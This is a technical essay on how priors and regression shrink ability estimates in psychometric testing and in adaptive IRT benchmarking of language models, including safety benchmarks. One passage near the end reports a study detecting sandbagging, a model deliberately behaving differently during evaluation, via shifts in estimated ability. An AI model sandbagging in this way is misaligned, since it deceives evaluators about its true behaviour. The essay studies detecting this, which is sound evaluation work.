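Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, and in those units the MLE and the EAP with a common prior understate the difference equally. Measurement error inflates the spread of the MLEs, while shrinkage reduces both the difference and the spread of the EAP scores. In *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, Gilbert used a simulation and an empirical application to show that scoring people first and then comparing the scores gave smaller standardised treatment effects than estimating ability and the effect together.

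EAP scores with group priors give the right difference between group means but have too little spread, so they exaggerate the standardised effect. They can also raise the false-positive rate of a significance test. If the analyst estimates each group's prior mean from the same answers used for scoring, the variance of the scores within a group is 0.80, but the group's average varies between samples as if that variance were 1.25. In large samples, an ordinary test at the 5% level would then give a significant result for two identical groups about 12% of the time. This may be one reason why scoring models that match the study design can produce more false positives.

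Plausible values restore the missing spread, but not a group difference that the prior left out. The fourth row of the table gives an example, in which a researcher compares two groups that the survey's regression did not distinguish. Surveys therefore include many background variables in the regression, many of which are not of interest in themselves.

### The fairness objection

A plausible value is a poor individual score because two pupils with the same background and the same answers can get different random draws. An EAP estimate with a group prior is not random, but it is open to Brennan's objection to Kelley's formula. Suppose two examinees give the same answers, which taken alone point to an ability of 1.5. The first comes from a group with mean 0 and the second from a group with mean 1. With a weight of 0.8 on the answers, their estimates are 1.2 and 1.4. If the pass mark is 1.3,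 the first fails and the second passes.

As with Kelley's formula, the group prior makes scores more accurate on average but biases them for individuals. An employer who used the MLE would tend to overestimate both examinees, especially the one from the weaker group. But if two people both have a true ability of 1.5, the one from the weaker group will average 1.2 over repeated tests and the other 1.4. The most able members of the weaker group are underestimated the most, and they can reduce the bias only by answering more questions.

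In *Item Selection and Ability Estimation in Adaptive Testing*, van der Linden and Pashley see no statistical objection to basing priors on information about the examinee, but they warn that general background variables easily lead to social bias and should not be used. Scores on earlier related tests are less troubling because they measure something the examinee has done, but they can also lower the estimate for someone who has since improved.

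Van der Linden concluded in 1999 that only the assumption of unfairness to students kept earlier scores from being used more widely in education, according to *Empirical Priors in Polytomous Computerized Adaptive Tests* (Frans, Braeken and colleagues, 2023). Frans and colleagues expect less resistance in clinics, where practitioners already combine test results with the patient's history and reports from other people to make a diagnosis. Matteucci and Veldkamp, in *On the Use of MCMC CAT with Empirical Prior Information*, consider background information acceptable in medicine and personnel selection but not in exams or admission tests. Their position on personnel selection is debatable, since a rejected applicant has much the same grounds for complaint as a rejected student.

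A compromise is to use the extra information to choose the items and then leave it out of the final score. Van der Linden and Pashley suggest calculating that score from the likelihood alone, and Matteucci and Veldkamp also suggest dropping the background information at the final stage. This suits a very strong examinee because the items can be matched to their ability and no prior pulls the score down. In the worked case, 30 items of difficulty 2 give the MLE a standard error of about 0.56 at ability 4. If the software uses earlier results to choose 30 items of difficulty 4 instead, the standard error falls to 0.37. The likelihood remains valid because the software chose the items using only information it already had.

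### A prior for each examinee

Van der Linden's 1999 method, which he and Pashley describe, sets up an adaptive test using the same kind of regression as the surveys. The software fits the regression to earlier examinees' answers, with predictors such as previous test results. Each new examinee gets a normal prior centred on their predicted ability, with variance σ², the variance in ability that the predictors leave unexplained. The software picks a first item to suit the prediction. Varying the first item in this way also protects the item bank, because a test that starts everyone at the same ability keeps showing the same few opening items, which soon become widely known.

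Van der Linden and Pashley consider the starting point a serious problem only for short tests, such as a ten-item test in a battery. They say the estimate generally has time to recover from a bad start on tests of more than 20 to 30 items.

A personal prior helps an exceptional examinee only to the extent that the predictors are exceptional too. Suppose ability and an earlier test score both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The predicted ability is then 0.8 times the earlier score, and the unexplained variance is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. Examinees with a true ability of 4 have earlier scores that average 3.2, so their predictions average only 2.56. With test information I, their average shortfall is

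(4 − 2.56) / (1 + 0.36 × I)

The next table compares this with the shortfall under a standard normal prior. The last two columns show examinees at ability 4 whose earlier scores were 5 and 0, which give predictions of 4 and 0.

| Test information | Common prior | Personal prior, average | Personal prior, earlier score 5 | Personal prior, earlier score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 1.92 |
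| 9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

On the more informative test, the average improvement is small even though the earlier score is a good predictor. An examinee whose record already showed the exceptional ability gets an unbiased estimate. If the record was ordinary, the estimate is pulled down about twice as far as under the common prior, because the personal prior is narrower.

Matteucci and Veldkamp reported larger benefits from simulated adaptive tests with a bank of 500 items. They ran 100 tests at each ability level and ended each test when its information at the current estimate passed 10. At ability 3, tests with the standard normal prior took 12.5 items on average and underestimated ability by 0.23, close to the 0.27 that Kelley's formula predicts. Tests with the personal prior took 10.2 items and overestimated it by 0.05. At ability 0, both methods used slightly more than five items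 and had little bias.

The simulation gave the personal prior an advantage at the extremes. Matteucci and Veldkamp generated each examinee's predictor from their true ability, so that at every ability level the prior was centred on the true value on average. In a population that followed the regression, the predictions for the strongest examinees would be too low on average, as they are in the example with a correlation of 0.8. The results therefore show how much a personal prior can help an examinee whose strength is already on record.

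Another of their comparisons separates the effect of the prior from that of the starting point. On ten-item tests at ability 3, the typical error was 0.34 with the standard method and 0.27 with a personal prior throughout. Using the personal information only to choose the first item, with the standard prior still in the estimate, helped little. The typical error was 0.33, and the bias was −0.12, compared with −0.06 for the standard method.

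Matteucci and Veldkamp also simulated an adaptive version of a number-series test used in personnel selection, using the estimated abilities of 660 real examinees. Each examinee's personal prior came from their score on a test of visual patterns. Near the middle of the ability range, the test took nine or ten items with every method. In the highest group, with abilities from 1.2 to 1.5, it averaged 24.4 items with the personal prior and 29.6 with the standard one. The test stayed long even with the personal prior because only one of the bank's 499 items had a difficulty in that range.

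### When the personal prior is wrong

Frans and colleagues deliberately gave their simulated patients bad priors. They modelled the item banks on PROMIS, a widely used American system of health questionnaires, where a higher θ means more severe symptoms. Each of the 200 banks had 30 or 60 items with five answer categories. From each bank, 900 simulated patients, with θ values spread evenly from −1 to 3, took adaptive tests. A test ended when the standard error reached 0.316, which corresponds to a total precision of 10.

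Each personal prior had a mean at the patient's true level, or 1 or 2 units above or below it, and a variance of 1, 0.5 or 0.25. The results below are for tests with a minimum of four items. Priors that were too high gave nearly the same averages as priors that were too low.

| Centre of the prior | Variance 1: items | Variance 1: bias | Variance 0.5: items | Variance 0.5: bias | Variance 0.25: items | Variance 0.25: bias |
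|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.26 | 0.004 | 4.15 | 0.003 | 4.05 | 0.004 |
| 1 too low | 4.34 | 0.051 | 4.30 | 0.100 | 4.23 | 0.188 |
| 2 too low | 4.53 | 0.111 | 4.57 | 0.216 | 4.91 | 0.403 |

The bias columns give the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction. With the standard normal prior, the test used 4.13 items on average and had a bias of 0.080. That prior's centre was on average 1.3 units from the patients' true levels, so it behaved much like a personal prior with a variance of 1 and an error of about 1.3 units.

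A wrongly centred prior does more damage when it is narrow because it contributes more precision. A prior with variance 0.25 contributes 4 units, so if a test stopped at a total precision of exactly 10, the prior would have a weight of 0.4, and centring it 2 units too low would lower the estimate by 0.8. The observed bias was about half of that because four informative items took the total precision to nearly 20. The minimum test length limited the bias, but with it a correct personal prior barely shortened the test. Without the minimum, such a prior cut the average length from 2.6 items to 2.3.

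The direction of the prior's error mattered for patients at the edge of the item bank. If a patient at 3 had a prior centred on 5, the test tried to select items at a level where the bank had few, and it became very long. Of the tests from the smaller banks, 2.3% ran out of items, and about nine in ten of those had used a personal prior. If the same patient had a prior centred on 2, the test selected from a level with plenty of informative items and finished quickly with an estimate that was too low. An examinee far above the calibration population is likely to be underestimated in this second way.

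Frans and colleagues then tested a more realistic prior for a 12-item interview about personality problems. Before the interview, a clinician gives the patient an overall rating from 0 to 4. Each rating had its own prior, with a mean and variance taken from the relation between ratings and trait levels in an earlier clinical sample. Compared with a standard normal prior, these priors shortened the test for 68% of 5,000 simulated patients and lengthened it for 3%. The median reduction was one item, or 20%. The estimates were about as accurate as those from the standard normal prior, with a smaller error for 51% of patients and a larger one for 49%.

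These priors were relatively safe because their variances reflected how loosely the ratings predicted the trait. The prior for a rating of 3, for example, had a variance of 0.60 and saved almost nothing for patients with that rating. Frans and colleagues conclude that a prior whose variance accurately reflects its uncertainty largely avoids the danger of a bad starting point. But their simulation used the same relation between rating and trait as the sample that supplied the priors. That relation could differ for a new kind of patient, and a clinician could not detect the difference from the old sample's variance.

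### Fitting a prior to the examinees

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from data instead of assuming it. In its simplest form, the scorer first calculates an MLE or WLE for every examinee, along with its error variance, 1/I. The average of these scores estimates μ. Their variance is too large to serve as σ², because it includes measurement error, so the scorer subtracts that part:

σ² = variance of the scores − average error variance

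The scorer then calculates a MAP or EAP estimate for each examinee, using a normal prior with this μ and σ². If 100 examinees have scores with mean 0 and variance 1.25, and the average error variance is 0.25, the fitted prior is standard normal. Software usually estimates μ and σ² in one step by maximising the same product of integrals as in the latent regression, but without background variables.

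Repeating the procedure with thousands more examinees from the old population would make the estimates of μ and σ more precise, but they would still be 0 and 1, and the examinee at 4 would still get 3.23 on the 30 items of difficulty 2. Jordan notes that a good fit during calibration provides some evidence that the assumed ability distribution is right. That evidence applies to the calibration examinees, not to a stronger group that arrives later.

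Including the new examinee in the fit changes little. When one score at a distance d from the mean joins n others, the mean moves by d/(n + 1) and the variance grows by roughly d²/(n + 1). The next table shows a newcomer's score on the 30 items after the prior is refitted to the 100 earlier examinees plus newcomers whose answers all point to an ability of 4.

| Newcomers at 4 | Fitted μ | Fitted σ | MAP estimate for a newcomer |
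|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.07 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.48 | 3.60 |

Including one newcomer in the data used to estimate the prior reduces the 0.77 shortfall by 0.07. With 1,000 earlier examinees instead of 100, the reduction would be only about 0.01. Including ten newcomers removes nearly half the shortfall, mostly by widening the prior for everyone, which makes ordinary examinees' scores less accurate. Treating the ten as a separate group with its own mean would center their prior at 4 and remove the shortfall.

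A separate group does not work for a single newcomer, because the only estimate of the group's mean would be the newcomer's own score. The prior would add no information, and the result would be the MLE. A regression on date can provide a useful prior for the first member of a stronger group without using that group's scores. It extends the past trend, as an evaluator might do with the release dates of AI models. Part of the reported gain then comes from the trend. With a weight of 0.8 on the answers, a fifth of the predicted gain enters the score even if the examinee has not improved, and the fraction is larger when the items are too easy to measure the gain.

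## Adaptive tests of language models

AI researchers test models on standard question sets called benchmarks. Some contain hundreds of thousands of questions, and a large model may need days or weeks to answer them. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this time by adding IRT-based adaptive testing to HELM, a framework for running many benchmarks. Shorter tests give the prior more influence over the score.

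Four studies show what evaluators do in practice. Hofmann and colleagues call their method Fluid Benchmarking, and Li and colleagues call theirs ATLAS. Spagliardi and colleagues apply the same tools to safety benchmarks, as does *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Models used to calibrate items | Estimator | Prior on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
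| Hofmann and colleagues | 102 | MAP | Not specified |
| Li and colleagues | 3,467 to 4,680 per benchmark | EAP | Not specified |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | 29 to 82 per benchmark | MAP | Standard normal |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Up to 192 | MAP | Standard normal |

### The prior in Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues say they score models by MAP, but the formula they print contains only the likelihood, so, taken literally, it defines the MLE. The paper and its appendices don't give the prior's mean or standard deviation, or any limits on θ.

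A standard normal prior is a reasonable guess, because Spagliardi and colleagues used one when they extended Fluid Benchmarking to safety, and they describe their fitting procedure as nearly the same. But Hofmann and colleagues calibrated with hierarchical priors, whose settings the software estimates from the data, while Spagliardi and colleagues fixed their priors in advance.

A standard normal scoring prior may fit the scale badly. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary training run on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense questions, in which the model's ability rises from −7 to 7. As it rises, the most informative items shift from very easy to very hard. A standard normal prior puts about one examinee in 800 billion above 7.

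Test lengths in the study ranged from 10 to 500 items. The next table shows how far a standard normal prior would lower the MAP score of a model with ability 4 at those lengths, if all items have discrimination 1 and the model earns its expected score.

| Items | Shortfall with items at difficulty 4 | Shortfall with items at difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
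| 500 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

A real adaptive test of 10 items would have a larger shortfall than the middle column shows, because its first few items would be much easier. More discriminating items would reduce the shortfall at every length. The prior could therefore have a large effect on estimates from the shortest tests and very little on those from the longest.

### What the results of Fluid Benchmarking can reveal

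Hofmann and colleagues followed six models through pretraining, the first long pass over text, and tested between 61 and 94 saved copies (checkpoints) of each model on six benchmarks. With 10 items per benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking did better than accuracy on 10 random items by every measure in the study, but none of these measures would detect a score that is too low.

The average distance between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that test the same capability fell from 20.0 to 10.1. The rank correlation between a checkpoint's place in the training run and its score rose from 0.47 to 0.76. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, which shrinkage usually leaves unchanged when all tests have the same length.

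The remaining measure of quality is how much the scores fluctuate during training. For n checkpoints it is

variation = n/(n − 1) × (sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring checkpoints) / |last score − first score|

If the prior multiplies every score by 0.7, the factor cancels in the calculation of variation. A curve that rises at every step has a variation of n/(n − 1), however strongly the prior compresses it. With 10 items, Fluid Benchmarking reduced variation from 29.0 to 10.7.

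Because of the cancellation, uniform shrinkage can't explain the smoother curves either. To check the cause, Hofmann and colleagues applied their IRT scoring to randomly chosen items. With 100 items, the variation was 19.8 for plain accuracy, 17.8 for IRT scores on random items and 6.1 for the full method, so most of the improvement came from choosing the items adaptively.

The results for the six models do not show what happens above the calibration pool either. Hofmann and colleagues kept these models and their close relatives out of the calibration, but chose them because their checkpoints were public, not because they were stronger than the pool. A prior centred between the weakest and strongest checkpoints would raise the scores of early checkpoints and lower those of late ones, making the gain from training look smaller than it was.

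### Questions that no calibration model solved

Hofmann and colleagues note that the ability scale doesn't stop at the best calibration model, but that the items can create a practical ceiling. Questions that no calibration model answered correctly all receive in effect the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test soon gives these questions to a model stronger than every model in the pool, and their estimated difficulties don't show which are harder.

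The cause is a second kind of shrinkage, which affects the estimates of item difficulty instead of the examinee's ability. When every calibration model fails an item, the likelihood keeps rising with difficulty, and only the prior on difficulty keeps the estimate finite. Suppose 102 models have standard normal abilities, all items have discrimination 1, and the prior on difficulty is standard normal, as in the study by Spagliardi and colleagues. The most probable difficulty of an unsolved item is then about 3.7, whether its true difficulty is 5 or 8.

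Suppose a new model answers 80 of 100 unsolved items correctly. If the items' difficulty is set to 3.7, the model's MLE is 5.1 and its MAP estimate under a standard normal prior is 4.8. If their true difficulty is 8, the model's true ability is about 9.4, so the MAP estimate is 4.6 units too low. Dropping the prior on ability recovers only 0.3 of those units, because nearly all of the error comes from the item difficulties.

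Many evaluators discard unsolved items before calibration. Li and colleagues remove any item whose scores have a standard deviation below 1% across models. With thousands of models and answers marked right or wrong, this rule removes items that every model fails but keeps an item that even one model solves. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also drop items on which all models gave the same result. These items don't distinguish between models in the calibration pool, so discarding them makes sense for ranking those models, but some might be among the most useful for testing a stronger new model.

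Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the item parameters with results from new models. Each update must also link the new scale to the old one, because recentring on the stronger pool would otherwise hide progress. A procedure that Li and colleagues use in ATLAS could help. They divide each benchmark into groups of items and calibrate each group separately. Because every model answered every item, they can then align the groups by rescaling each one until the models have the same average ability and the same spread of abilities in all of them.

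An evaluator could connect old and new items in the same way if some models have taken both. Those models must be strong enough to solve some of the new items, because if they fail them all, the evaluator can't estimate how hard the new items are.

### How ATLAS scores a model

ATLAS reports the final EAP estimate from the test as a model's score. Li and colleagues check this score against a WLE computed from the model's answers to the whole item bank. They chose the WLE because it has low bias across the models' wide range of abilities, from about −3 to 3.

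The paper describes EAP as using prior knowledge of how abilities are distributed, but it doesn't specify that distribution, and its formula defines EAP only as the posterior mean. The authors also removed the very weakest models to make the calibration sample roughly normal, which is consistent with a normal prior but doesn't establish its mean or standard deviation.

The stopping rule limits how far a standard normal prior could shift an ability estimate. ATLAS calculates the standard error as 1/√I, where I is the test information from the items alone, so the prior does not count toward the precision needed to stop. The three standard error limits tested, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, require test information of 100, 25 and 11.1. At these limits, the prior would lower the estimate for a model at ability 2 by an average of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.17, and for a model at ability 4 by 0.04, 0.15 and 0.33.

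These figures assume that the items are as informative at the model's true ability as at its estimate. When a bank has too few hard items, the estimate stays below the true ability, and the items appear more informative than they are at the true ability. The test may then stop before it reaches the intended precision, or run to its maximum of 500 items.

EAP's stability matters mainly during the first few answers, and every test has at least 30 questions. Using the WLE for the final score would remove the pull of the prior without adding questions.

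ATLAS shows little sign of a large bias within the calibration range. Li and colleagues plotted its ability estimates for held-out models against reference estimates from the whole item bank, and found the points close to the line of perfect agreement, with minimal systematic drift. But they chose the held-out models at random within bands of ability, so these models had nearly the same ability distribution as the calibration pool.

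### The test on later models

Li and colleagues also tested ATLAS on newer models, using ARC, a benchmark of science questions. They calibrated the items on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 released later, leaving out 844 without a known release date. The next table compares the average absolute errors for the later models with those from the random split and from a test in which they withheld all 321 models of the Mixtral family from calibration.

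| Limit on the standard error | Random split | Mixtral models withheld | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.162 |

The error is higher for later models under every rule, and under the strictest rule it is higher by half. Li and colleagues conclude that the calibration transfers reasonably well to newer models. For typical later models, this conclusion is supported by how small the errors are compared with the spread of abilities in the pool.

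An average absolute error cannot show whether the prior pulled strong models down, because it treats scores that are too high and too low alike. Suppose the errors in the random split are normally distributed around zero. An average absolute error of 0.084 then implies a standard deviation of 0.105. Each of the following patterns would raise the average absolute error to 0.126:

| Errors for the later models | Average signed error |
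|---|---|
| No bias, but the standard deviation rises to 0.158 | 0.00 |
| Same scatter, with every score 0.11 too low | −0.11 |
| Same scatter, with every score 0.11 too high | +0.11 |
| One model in ten is 0.50 too low, and the rest are unchanged | −0.05 |

We would expect the last pattern if a few later models are far above the pool and the rest are ordinary. Later models are not necessarily more able, since a small model from June 2024 can easily be weaker than a large one from 2023. Averaging over all 322 models could therefore hide a serious underestimate of the strongest models' ability.

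Under the three stopping rules, from strictest to loosest, the error is 0.042, 0.037 and 0.045 higher than in the random split. The pull of the prior should grow as tests become less informative, but these increases are nearly constant. Much of the rise may therefore come from something else, such as item parameters that fit newer models less well. This evidence is weak because the minimum of 30 items makes the two looser rules almost the same in practice. Tests in the random split averaged 35 items under one and 30 under the other.

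The choice of reference also affects the error. When Li and colleagues used EAP instead of the WLE for the whole-bank reference, the error on HellaSwag under the strictest rule fell from 0.157 to 0.087. The two references must therefore differ by at least 0.07 on average, even though both use all 5,600 items. A standard normal prior should have almost no effect on an estimate from that many items. One possible cause of the difference is the grid of ability values used for EAP. If the posterior is much narrower than the gaps between grid points, the estimate lands on the nearest point. On the other four benchmarks, changing the reference moved the error by 0.02 or less under the same rule.

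None of the four studies reports an average signed error for models above its calibration pool. An evaluator could measure it by calibrating the items only on the weaker models and giving the strongest ones a short adaptive test. Subtracting each model's whole-bank WLE from its short-test score would give a signed error, and a negative average would indicate underestimation. The bank would need enough items that the strongest models often fail, or the whole-bank WLE would be too imprecise to show the difference. Scoring the same answers by EAP and WLE would separate the effect of the prior from errors in the item parameters.

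### Safety scores far out in the prior's tail

In safety testing, high ability means a strong tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards, which is often a refusal. A model can have high ability in this sense without being capable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that scored high on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to score low on one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A very capable model could therefore be near the middle of one scale and at the edge of another.

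Spagliardi and colleagues estimated abilities as high as 6.06 from the 1,000 items of the Anthropic Red Team benchmark. In a standard normal population, only about one examinee in 1.5 billion would score above that value. The result shows that 1,000 answers can move an estimate far from the prior mean even when the prior is badly matched. However, these models appear to belong to the calibration pool, so the result does not show how the method scores a model outside that pool.

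The prior can still have a considerable effect on such a score. At a MAP estimate of 6.06, it cancels 6.06 right answers, if every item has discrimination 1. A model at the top of the range gave about one unsafe answer in 1,000, but its MAP estimate would imply about seven. Far above the items' difficulty, the expected number of unsafe answers falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for each additional unit of ability. The MLE would therefore be about

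6.06 + ln(7.06) = 8.0

If every item has a discrimination of 2, the same calculation gives an MLE of about 6.8. The 1,000 answers moved the estimate far into the tail of the prior, but the prior could still be pulling it down by under one unit to about two, depending on the items' discrimination.

A short test would give the same model a much lower score. On this benchmark, the adaptive test needed at most 51 items to reach a rank correlation of 0.9 with the full safety score. A model that answers 51 items safely, all with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, has a MAP estimate of only 2.83. Short and long tests can rank models in a similar order but give very different ability estimates, so evaluators should not compare an old model's full-benchmark score with a new model's short-test score.

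Shrinkage can also make a model look safer than it is when the model has far more hazardous knowledge than the models in the calibration pool. Spagliardi and colleagues include WMDP (Bio), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They count a correct answer as unsafe, so a model with more of this knowledge has a lower safety ability. If a new model's safety ability is −3 and the test information is 5, a standard normal prior raises its average estimate to about −2.5.

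### When the fitted items discriminate too sharply

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that in a small calibration pool, an item can happen to separate the models almost perfectly, and an unrestricted fit then gives it an extremely high discrimination. To see how much of this was due to chance, they split the models into two halves and calibrated the items on each. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the 25 most discriminating items from one half kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination in the other. Adding priors on the item parameters raised this to 68%.

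An adaptive test tends to select items with high fitted discrimination, because an item's information grows with the square of its discrimination. If an item's true discrimination is 68% of the fitted value, the software overstates its information about twofold at the item's difficulty, and the test may stop too early.

Overestimating discrimination also compresses the scores of strong examinees, even without a prior on ability. Suppose a model's true ability is 2 units above a set of items whose true discrimination is 1, so it answers 88% of them correctly. If the software assumes a discrimination of 1/0.68, or 1.47, the MLE places the model only 1.36 units above the items. The share kept in the second half is only a rough guide to the true discrimination, but it suggests that evaluators should check their most informative items on models that were not used for calibration.

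Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored models by MAP under a standard normal prior and found that about ten adaptive items worked well on several benchmarks. On three of them, the adaptive items predicted the full-benchmark score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items did. The predictions used regression, which can correct for shrinkage among models like those in the pool. Each of the 20 trials held out a random quarter of the models, so the trials did not separately test models whose ability was outside the pool's range.

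The study also used changes in estimated ability to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately behaves differently during an evaluation. The researchers told models to be as cautious as possible when tested, then compared each model's new score on 40 items with its earlier score. When a model applied the instruction to every item, its estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 and by as much as 3.94, and the check caught 84% of these cases. Shrinkage would make such a rise look smaller, particularly if the model refused nearly everything, so an evaluator who relies on this check needs items that remain informative at very high levels of refusal.

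### How far the calibration pools lag behind

Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS both take their pools of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In the ARC test by Li and colleagues, about 90% of the models with known release dates appeared before May 2024, more than two and a half years before the frontier models of December 2026. The 102 models used by Hofmann and colleagues are even further behind because the study left out post-trained models.

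Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assembled a much newer pool. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, but only the small "mini" and "nano" versions from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations of flagship models.

These dates do not give a distance in θ, because none of the four studies places a current frontier model on its scale. Older benchmarks may be unable to measure that distance at all. On 500 items with discrimination 1 and difficulty 2, a perfect score gives a MAP estimate of 6.35 under a standard normal prior, whether the model's true ability is 8 or 12. The score of a frontier model that answers almost every item correctly would depend mainly on the items and the prior.

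Calibration pools are still small in newer systems. Ai2, where much of the work on Fluid Benchmarking took place, has since developed BenchMIRT, which estimates several capabilities at once. Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. A single question can draw on more than one capability, so a normal prior could cause the reverse shrinkage that Jordan described.

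## Predicting benchmark scores for models stronger than those seen

Evaluators often care more about a model's accuracy on a full benchmark than its position on an ability scale. To save computing time, they can run the model on a few questions and predict its results on the rest using data from models that have answered every question. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested these predictions on models stronger than any in that data, which the adaptive-testing studies did not do.

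The researchers compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Eighteen of the benchmarks test language models, and the other, ImageNet, tests image classifiers. Each benchmark had complete results for 83 to 448 models. In the same-pool condition, a random 75% of the models were known and the rest were new. In the stronger-model condition, the weakest 50% were known and the strongest 30% were new. Each new model answered 50 questions, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. The table gives the average absolute difference between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points, and includes results for 200 questions as well.

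| Method | How it predicts the full score | Same pool, 50 | Stronger models, 50 | Same pool, 200 | Stronger models, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW | Share right on random questions, corrected for their difficulty | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Plain sampling | Share right on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| GP-IRT | Mix of P-IRT and a weighted share right | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
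| P-IRT | IRT probabilities for the unanswered questions | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Weighted anchor points | Weighted share right on representative questions | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Double optimisation | Regression that learns questions and weights together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Random search | Ridge regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| Anchor-point predictor | Linear regression on representative questions | 3.6 | 13.4 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
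| Ridge regression | Ridge regression on one random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Principal components | Fills in answers from the main patterns among known models | 3.7 | 14.9 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Lasso | Regression that selects its own questions | 3.6 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 14.6 |

With 50 questions from the same pool, nine of the ten alternatives to plain sampling had a smaller average error, but for stronger models only AIPW did. The methods that rely on the new model's weighted or unweighted share of right answers had errors between 4.0 and 5.6 points, as did the two IRT methods. The other six, which learn from the known models how answers to a few questions relate to the rest, had errors between 8.2 and 16.6 points.

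### How regression resembles a prior

Ridge regression chooses a starting value w₀ and one weight w for each sampled question. It minimises

sum over known models of (full score − w₀ − sum of w × x)² + λ × sum of w²

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The predicted score of a new model is w₀ plus the weights of the questions it answers correctly. The last term penalises large weights. It has the same form as a normal prior centred on zero, but it applies to the weights and not to ability. If λ is very large, the weights shrink to almost nothing and every new model receives the average score of the known models.

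Regression pulls predictions toward the known models' average score even without a penalty. If the only predictor is the share of sampled questions a model answers correctly, the best-fitting line for a large group of known models is Kelley's formula, with their average score as the group mean. If they average 40% with a standard deviation of 8 points, a random sample of 50 questions has a reliability of about 0.57, and a new model whose true score is 75% will receive an average prediction of 60%. The known models act as the calibration population, and the prediction is too low for the same reason as in the shrinkage formula. Using only the weakest half of a pool as the known models strengthens the pull, because their scores vary less than the whole pool's, which lowers the reliability.

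Like the pull of a prior on ability, this pull should fade with more answers. With 200 questions, the shortfall in the example drops from 15 points to 5.5. But in the experiment, ridge regression's error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves chance error, as it did for plain sampling, so most of the remaining 11.1 points must be systematic error that does not depend on which questions are sampled.

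Questions that every known model failed are one likely cause. Because x is 0 for every known model on such a question, a nonzero weight would increase the penalty without improving the fit. The regression therefore sets the weight to zero, and solving the question does not raise a new model's predicted score. Suppose every known model fails the same 20% of a benchmark's questions and a new model solves half of them. Those questions add 10 points to its actual score, so even a regression that perfectly predicts its results on the other 80% will be 10 points too low, whether the sample has 50 questions or 200. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

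Their results also do not show the direction of the errors, because the averages and the plots both use absolute differences. An error of 11.1 points could combine predictions that are too high for some models and too low for others. One plot fits a pull toward the known models. On ImageNet, when the known models all had accuracies below 80%, ridge regression still worked well for new models within that range but much worse for those above it.

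*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) reports that, for new models from the same pool, its regression tended to predict scores that were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. It calls this a common result of regression to the mean. It also advises against using its selected questions for models much stronger or weaker than the known ones, because such models might pass or fail every question. Together with the algebra, this pattern suggests that the large errors for stronger models are most plausibly underestimates.

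### Why P-IRT loses less

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues introduced P-IRT in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which reduces large benchmarks to about 100 questions each. The method first fits a 2PL model with several abilities to the known models' answers. It then holds the item parameters fixed and estimates the new model's abilities from its answers to the selected questions. Finally, it uses these abilities to calculate the chance of a right answer to every other question:

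predicted score = (number right so far + sum of P(θ) over the unanswered questions) / number of questions in the benchmark

This is the domain score that Choi used, except that actual answers replace the probabilities wherever they are available.

P-IRT estimates ability without a prior. Maia Polo and colleagues maximise the likelihood of the new answers alone, which they note is the same as fitting a logistic regression. Normal priors are used only earlier, when the software estimates the known models' abilities and the item parameters. The software also estimates the means and variances of those priors from the data. Bowyer and colleagues also describe the ability step as maximum likelihood, as does *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which reran the tinyBenchmarks procedure with ten abilities and 100 questions.

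P-IRT's error of 5.1 points for stronger models therefore does not come from a prior on their ability, and the lack of one probably helped. Suppose a test measures a single ability, every item has discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, and a new model has ability 2. A standard normal prior would lower the model's predicted score by 3.4 points on 50 items (about 1.7 right answers) and by about 1 point on 200 items. Such a prior would have hurt P-IRT noticeably on the shorter test, but it could not have produced an error as persistent as that of ridge regression.

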